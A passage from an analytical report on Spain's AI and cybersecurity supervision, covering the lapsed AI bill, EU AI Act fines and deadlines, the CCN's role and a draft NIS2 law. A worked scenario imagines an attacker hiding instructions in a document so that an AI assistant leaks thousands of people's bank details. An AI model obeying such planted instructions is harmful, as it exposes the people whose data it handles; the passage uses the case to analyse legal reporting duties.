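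On balance, the government's case for specialist supervisors is convincing for banking and medicine. It is weaker for cybersecurity, because a poisoned dataset is much the same technical problem in a bank as in a hospital. A shared technical service would handle that problem better than half a dozen separate teams. The CCN has much of the expertise needed, though companies might hesitate to open their models to an intelligence service.

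### Fines and serious incidents

These maximum fines show how the bill ranked security failures. Large companies would face the higher of the two figures, while small and medium-sized ones could face the lower.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a prohibited AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Failing to report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% |
| Selling a high-risk system that fails the technical requirements, including Article 15 | €7.5 million or 1% |
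| Minor breaches, such as giving an authority incomplete information | €500,000 or 0.5% |

A developer would therefore have risked a larger fine for hiding an incident than for selling the vulnerable system that caused it. This would have given companies a reason to report incidents, but it would also have kept the fine for weak security relatively low. The EU Act would allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% for selling such a system as well. A company that admitted responsibility and paid early could have halved its fine.

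Public bodies would not have paid fines. If a ministry broke the rules, the supervisor would have issued a formal reprimand and could have ordered corrections, and individual officials might have faced disciplinary proceedings. These consequences are stronger than those a ministry faces under the ENS.

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident is serious if it leads to either of those outcomes, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

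Not every attack on an AI system counts as a serious incident. A provider probably has to report an attack that poisons a recruitment system's training data and makes it start rejecting women, but probably not one that only copies the model, although the theft may make later attacks much easier. Reports go to the AI supervisor, not to CCN-CERT or INCIBE-CERT, the response teams that could help contain the attack. The bill would have let AESIA work with the other market surveillance authorities to coordinate emergency measures after a serious incident, but it did not require AESIA to pass reports to either response team.

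### What the lapse changes

On 5 October 2026 the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called a general election for 29 November. The decree dissolving parliament took effect when it was published the next day and ended the bill's passage, according to González Senosiain's *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (2026). Caballero's *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (2026) also listed AI regulation among the measures that the early election had stopped. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen con el fin* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals in progress at the dissolution. Parliament can debate them again only if someone reintroduces them, and they must then go through the whole procedure from the start.

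The Act remains in force, but its obligations take effect at different times. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | February 2025 |
| National authorities and penalties | August 2025 |
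| Most transparency duties | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including their Article 15 duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including its Article 15 duties | 2 August 2028 |

Because of the postponement, less of the Act took effect on its general start date in August. De la Serna (2026) points out in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that new transparency duties began then, but protection against AI tools used in employment and migration was delayed. The delay also covers the security requirements in Article 15, so no company in Spain can breach them until December 2027. Incident reporting under Article 73 has little practical effect before then either, since it concerns high-risk systems.

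Sources disagree about what AESIA can do in the meantime. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that AESIA had held full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. This contradicts the preamble to the government's bill, under which only a measure with the rank of law can define infringements, grade penalties and give an authority the power to impose them.

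The government's reading is more persuasive. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025, which may explain El Plural's date, but that chapter sets maximum fines and leaves member states to write the detailed rules. AESIA's statute is only a royal decree, so it cannot supply those rules. A company that AESIA fined under the Act today would have strong grounds to appeal.

AESIA's power to inspect is less certain. The statute mentions inspection, and the Act gives market surveillance authorities wide powers to demand documents and test systems. But a member state must first designate those authorities, which the bill was supposed to do. If a company refused to cooperate, AESIA would have to defend its authority without the law that the government had considered necessary.

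AESIA can still publish guides, represent Spain in European discussions and prepare its inspectors. It can also help companies test their systems under the 2023 royal decree on AI sandboxes, which the bill would have repealed. Other authorities keep their powers under other laws. If a banned AI system also misuses personal data, for example, the AEPD can fine its operator under data protection law.

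The lapse therefore harms enforcement of the bans and transparency duties sooner than it harms AI security. A new parliament has about a year to pass a law before the first Article 15 duties begin. That is not long, because the supervisors will also need time to recruit people who can test a model.

### The CCN's indirect routes into the Act

AESIA's cybersecurity guide would be an obvious place for the CCN's advice. The guide came out of Spain's pilot sandbox, in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with officials and outside experts. It covers attacks beyond those listed in Article 15, such as inferring confidential information from a model's power consumption or overloading the model with queries that take a lot of computation. It suggests controls for each weakness, such as keeping a record of every change to the training data, limiting the number of queries from one address,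 or having one team attack the model while another builds it.

AESIA drew mainly on international sources for the guide. The reference list includes the standards body ISO, the American standards institute NIST, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and even Germany's federal cybersecurity office, but not the CCN or the ENS. The omission is odd because one of the guide's two worked examples is an automatic system for granting public aid, used by central, regional and local administrations, all of which are bound by the ENS. AESIA advises administrations that install the system on their own premises to study the supplier's manuals and train their staff, but does not explain how this fits with their duties under the ENS.

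The CCN could also provide AESIA with training or technical opinions under a cooperation agreement. AESIA's statute already provides for channels with the Ministry of Defence, and the Act requires national authorities to have staff with a deep understanding of cybersecurity. However, the lapsed bill did not require an agreement between the CCN and AESIA, and the agreements it described were for AESIA to help other supervisors.

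The bill would also have let supervisors send a system to a laboratory or specialist body for tests, with the provider paying if the system failed. Laboratories that already work under the CCN's certification scheme would have been well placed to run these tests. The CCN might then have influenced enforcement through its testing methods, without authority over the result.

Under Article 42(2) of the Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme, as far as the certificate covers those requirements. The first such scheme uses Common Criteria, which the CCN's certification body already works with.

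The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 requires each member state to have a national authority that supervises these schemes. The CCN is the natural candidate in Spain, but its national certification work does not by itself prove that it has this role. EU law treats issuing certificates and supervising them as separate roles, even when the same authority does both. If the CCN has either role under an EU scheme, its work could directly affect how a Spanish supervisor applies Article 15 of the AI Act.

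Even then, the presumption would be narrow. It would not cover data poisoning, for example, if the laboratory had tested only the system's encryption and access controls. The CCN's LINCE method is a national scheme, so a LINCE certificate does not create the presumption. Nor would a national certificate based on the CCN's new methodology for products that contain AI. A supervisor could accept either certificate as evidence of good security, but would be free to reach a different conclusion.

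## Who supervises operators and handles incidents under NIS2

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as products. If someone attacks an organisation through one of these systems, ordinary cybersecurity law determines which response team helps and which authority inspects the organisation's defences. Spain's main law on this is still the *Real Decreto-ley 12/2018* (BOE, 2018), which transposed the first EU directive on network security. Member states had until October 2024 to transpose its successor, NIS2, but Spain missed the deadline.

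### The law in force

The decree-law covers operators of essential services, which are public or private bodies that provide services such as energy or health care and that the authorities have listed. It also covers digital service providers, which are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies, except small firms. A company that develops AI models is covered only if it also meets one of these definitions.

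Article 11 divides incidents among three response teams:

- CCN-CERT serves the public sector, as Law 40/2015 defines it.
- INCIBE-CERT serves private operators, other companies and citizens. INCIBE runs it jointly with the Interior Ministry's National Centre for the Protection of Critical Infrastructure (CNPIC) when the victim is a critical operator.
- ESPDEF-CERT, the military team, supports the other two when they need it, and always takes part if the operator matters to national defence.

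The CCN coordinates the technical response of the public-sector teams. In especially serious cases, as defined by regulation, CCN-CERT coordinates all the teams, including those that serve private companies.

The teams receive the incident reports, but these are formally addressed to a supervising authority, which also uses them to check on the operator. Under Article 9, the Ministry of Defence, "through the National Cryptologic Centre", supervises public-sector operators and digital service providers that are not critical. The CCN therefore already supervises, as well as advising and responding to incidents. It can demand documents, audit an operator or order an outside audit, and tell the operator to correct faults. Such an operator also needs a binding report from the CCN before it can contractually require stricter security from its cloud provider, which could matter for an AI assistant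 that runs in a supplier's cloud.

This role covers only the public bodies on the list and the few that provide digital services, and these bodies face weaker penalties than private operators, which risk fines of up to €1 million. Public administrations that break the rules receive only an order to put things right and, possibly, a proposal for disciplinary action.

### A new centre and three control authorities

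The Ministerio del Interior's draft cybersecurity law, the *Anteproyecto de Ley de Coordinación y Gobernanza de la Ciberseguridad*, would make a new National Cybersecurity Centre in the prime minister's office the single competent authority for cybersecurity (Article 6). The centre would manage large-scale crises and replace the DSN as the contact point for other EU countries. It would also direct three control authorities, which would do the everyday supervision.

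The draft distinguishes essential entities from important ones. Essential entities are mainly large organisations in highly critical sectors, such as energy and transport. Important entities are mostly medium-sized or in less critical sectors.

| Organisation | Supervisor now | Control authority under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies that are not critical | Defence, through the CCN, if they are on the list or provide digital services | Defence, through the CCN |
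| Critical operators | Interior, through CNPIC | Interior, through its Cybersecurity Coordination Office |
| Digital service providers | Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and AI | Digital ministry, which also takes digital infrastructure |
| Other essential entities | The authority for their sector | Interior |
| Other important entities | The authority for their sector, if they are on the list | Digital ministry |

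INCIBE would remain a response team without supervisory powers. The draft does not mention AESIA, but AESIA's president is also the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, one of the two secretaries of state through whom the digital ministry would act.

### What the CCN would gain

The biggest change for the CCN is the number of bodies it would supervise. Article 7.1(a) of the draft assigns it the essential and important entities under Law 40/2015, "not being critical entities". Ministries, regional governments, provincial councils and large cities would all be essential, and other municipalities with more than 20,000 inhabitants would be important. They would not need to be put on a list first. The draft excludes administrative bodies that work in national security, defence or public security, so the CCN would not supervise its parent body.

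Articles 30 to 32 set out the inspection powers. The CCN could inspect an essential entity on site, make random checks, order regular or extraordinary audits and scan for weaknesses. It could inspect an important entity only after evidence or signs of a breach. In both cases it could issue binding instructions with a deadline, or make the entity disclose what it had done wrong.

Article 30.3 could extend the CCN's supervision beyond the public sector, because supervisory measures "may also be applied" to outside technology suppliers that serve a supervised body. If a ministry's AI assistant ran on a company's servers, the CCN could ask the company for information or order it to correct a fault, rather than having to rely on the contract and the supplier's ENS certificate. The draft does not specify how far an inspection of a supplier could go, or who would supervise a supplier that already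 answered to the digital ministry.

Under Article 36 of the draft, the control authorities would deal with serious and minor breaches, and the responsible minister would deal with very serious ones after a report from the new centre. The largest fines would reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But under Article 43, breaches by public-sector bodies "shall not be subject to sanction". Every body in the CCN's field belongs to the public sector, so the CCN could establish a breach, order a correction and propose disciplinary proceedings, but it could not fine anyone. The draft is more lenient in this respect than the law in force, which exempts only "public administrations" and so, on a strict reading, does not exempt state-owned companies.

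Three other provisions would strengthen the CCN outside its own field:

- CCN-CERT would coordinate the national technical response to any significant incident, on the new centre's instructions.
- It would run the national platform through which companies as well as public bodies would normally report incidents.
- The CCN's director would be Spain's national cybersecurity certification authority under EU law. This would give the CCN a formal role in the certificates that create a presumption of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

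Article 9 assigns private essential entities to INCIBE-CERT, but Article 31.12 describes CCN-CERT as the reference team for essential entities in general. This is probably a drafting error, but parliament would need to correct it because it concerns the division of responsibility between the two teams.

### The ENS as proof of compliance

The new centre would decide which security measures essential and important entities must take, using the ENS and equivalent international standards as a basis. The CCN can authorise a "specific compliance profile", a set of security measures for a particular type of organisation. Under Article 15.2, the profile for essential and important entities "shall accredit compliance" with the new law's risk-management measures for bodies already subject to the ENS.

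A private company could choose to be assessed against the same profile, with the same effect. Essential entities would need a certificate, while important ones could assess themselves. The ENS now applies to companies mainly through public contracts. Under the draft, an electricity company with no public customers could use it to satisfy the Interior Ministry, so the CCN would influence the security of companies it did not supervise.

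The ENS has no measures specific to AI, so if the profile simply copied it, a company could hold valid proof of compliance while its AI assistant followed instructions hidden in an email. But the draft allows a profile to include measures from outside the ENS, so the CCN could add the controls on AI agents from its guide BP/36. That would make voluntary advice part of the evidence that a supervisor expects to see.

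### Where the draft stands in December 2026

On 8 July 2026 the European Commission referred Spain, Ireland, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to fully transpose NIS2, according to MLex's *NIS2 transposition failures by four countries are referred to top EU court* (2026). The four were by then more than 20 months late, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Commission asked for a lump sum from each country and a daily penalty until it reports full transposition. Piñeiro (2026), in *Bruselas remite a España al Tribunal de Justicia de la UE*, reported that Spain's referral also covered a directive on the funds banks must hold to absorb losses. Such cases usually take more than a year, so a judgment is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

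It is unclear whether the government ever sent the draft to parliament. If it did, the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October; otherwise it remains a government proposal, which a new government can change or drop. Either way, the text needs revision because some of its deadlines for registering companies passed in January and April 2025.

The government could avoid the ordinary procedure by issuing a decree-law, which takes effect at once but needs parliament's approval within 30 days. It did this in 2018, when it was four months late in transposing the first NIS directive and the Commission had already opened a case. The decree-law's preamble relies on a Constitutional Court judgment that accepted late transposition as a possible ground for urgency. By July 2026 the government had not issued a decree-law for NIS2. Until a new text appears in the official gazette, it is safest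 to assume that the 2018 rules still apply.

Even if the draft passed quickly, the CCN would not gain its larger area of responsibility immediately. The government would have 12 months to approve the new centre's structure, and under the draft's third transitional provision the current authorities and response teams would stay in place until the centre started work. Spain will go through the next 12 to 18 months, which del Castillo's interviewees expect to be decisive, with its current institutions.

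### One leak, three victims

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a document, and an AI assistant that reads it sends the attacker the names, addresses and bank details of several thousand people. This happens at a ministry, an online shop with 12 employees and a large electricity distributor that the state has designated as critical. Each discovers the leak at 9:00 on a Monday.

| Victim | Now | Under the draft |
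|---|---|---|
| Ministry | CCN-CERT handles the incident; the CCN is also the supervisor if the ministry is a listed operator and not critical | Reports to the CCN as control authority, through CCN-CERT |
| Online shop | No duty to report under cybersecurity law; INCIBE-CERT can help | No duty to report under cybersecurity law |
| Electricity distributor | Reports to Interior's CNPIC, through INCIBE-CERT | Reports to Interior's Cybersecurity Coordination Office, through INCIBE-CERT; Interior's own response team joins in |

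The current duty is less certain than it appears in the table. Under Article 19 of the decree-law, an operator must report incidents that could significantly disrupt its service, but the assistant may keep working normally while it leaks data. The importance of the stolen information and the damage to the operator's reputation count in favour of reporting, so a cautious operator would report the leak. A ministry must also tell the CCN about incidents with a significant impact on security under the ENS. The draft would remove most of the doubt, because considerable harm to other people would make an incident significant even if the service never stopped.

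The decree-law requires a first report "without undue delay", updates as necessary, and a final report after the operator has resolved the incident. It does not specify a number of hours. The draft does, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds its own deadline:

| Deadline | Report | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Early warning, including any suspicion of a malicious act | Ministry and distributor, under the draft |
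| Thursday, 9:00 | Full notification, with a first assessment of the impact | Ministry and distributor, under the draft |
| Thursday, 9:00 | Data breach notification to the AEPD | All three, now and under the draft |
| One month after the full notification | Final report on the cause and the remedies | Ministry and distributor, under the draft |

The GDPR applies to the shop despite its size. The shop must notify the AEPD of the breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, which would be hard to argue about stolen bank details. If the risk is high, the shop must also tell the people affected. The decree-law already obliges the response teams and supervisors to inform the AEPD about possible data breaches, but the shop must still file its own report.

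From December 2027, the AI Act could also require the assistant's supplier to report a serious incident, but only if the assistant is a high-risk system. An assistant that answers questions about electricity bills almost certainly is not, but the ministry's assistant might be if it helps decide who receives benefits. Because the leak was deliberate, the Interior Ministry's coordination office would also pass the case to prosecutors.

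The ministry's leak could therefore involve the CCN, the AEPD, the Interior Ministry and an AI supervisor. Neither the decree-law nor the draft requires the cybersecurity authorities to inform the AI supervisor. If a hospital used the same model with the same weakness, the AI supervisor might learn of it only from the supplier.

The shop would lose some legal certainty under the draft. The 2018 decree-law expressly makes INCIBE-CERT the reference team for citizens and private bodies of every size. The draft would repeal that decree-law and, in Article 9, assign INCIBE-CERT only the essential and important entities outside the public sector. INCIBE could still help small firms as part of its general work, but the new law would not designate INCIBE-CERT as their reference team.

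### One centre or several teams

In the preamble to its draft, the Ministerio del Interior justifies the new centre as a way to overcome the current dispersion of powers. In the three leaks above, the attacker used the same technique against the same kind of assistant, but CCN-CERT would see the ministry's case, INCIBE-CERT would see the distributor's, and perhaps nobody would see the shop's. A single centre could notice the pattern and warn everyone who used the same model. Companies that work in several sectors would also benefit from a single set of requirements.

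Specialised teams have advantages that a merger could destroy. An engineer who restores a power company's control systems needs different knowledge from one who restores a town hall's tax records, and these systems will still differ even though AI may make attack techniques more alike. Victims are also more likely to call people they already know, and separate teams are less likely to all fail at once.

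The draft would keep the response teams separate, put a new centre above them, and add a specialised contact point for each sector. An operator might have to deal with a response team, a control authority and a sectoral contact point, all under the centre's direction. The case for common requirements and a shared view of incidents is strong, but Spain could achieve much of this with a well-run reporting platform and a duty to share warnings. The centre would justify the extra layer if it could settle disputes between ministries, which the present coordinating committees have no clear power to do. Its ability to do so would depend largely on its staff and rank, which the draft leaves to a later royal decree.

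### An intelligence service as supervisor

The CCN's place inside the CNI is also a problem because a supervisor should be open about how it reaches its decisions, and the CNI's work is secret by law. An intelligence service may want to keep quiet about a software flaw that it could use itself, even though defenders want the manufacturer to fix it quickly. This conflict could arise in practice under the draft, because the new centre could choose CCN-CERT as the team that receives reports of vulnerabilities and negotiates when to publish them.

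The CCN's roles also conflict. It would write the guides, authorise the compliance profiles, help after an attack and then judge whether the victim had followed the rules. A ministry might hesitate to call CCN-CERT if the same organisation could later censure it. Under Article 22, reporting an incident does not increase the reporting body's liability. But Article 31.12 allows inspectors to ask CCN-CERT for support, and the draft does not require the people who help to be separate from those who inspect.

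In the CCN's favour, it has protected government systems for two decades and already supervises some public operators under the 2018 law. A new inspectorate would have to compete with it for the same few specialists. Most private companies would answer to the digital or interior ministry rather than to an intelligence service. NIS2 requires the authority to be operationally independent of the public bodies it supervises. The CCN could plausibly meet that condition for a health or education ministry, since it does not answer to either.

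For public bodies, the argument from expertise is stronger than the objection. A ministry already relies on the CCN for technical advice, and its inspectors need to understand its systems. The objection is stronger for private AI suppliers under Article 30.3, which might have to show an intelligence service how their models work, and for companies whose incident reports would pass through a platform run by CCN-CERT. The draft lets each response team see only information that concerns its own responsibilities, but CCN-CERT would also coordinate the response to every significant incident, so its responsibilities, and therefore its access, would be broad. A separate inspection unit, published decisions and a civilian operator for the platform would address much of the objection while keeping the CCN's expertise.
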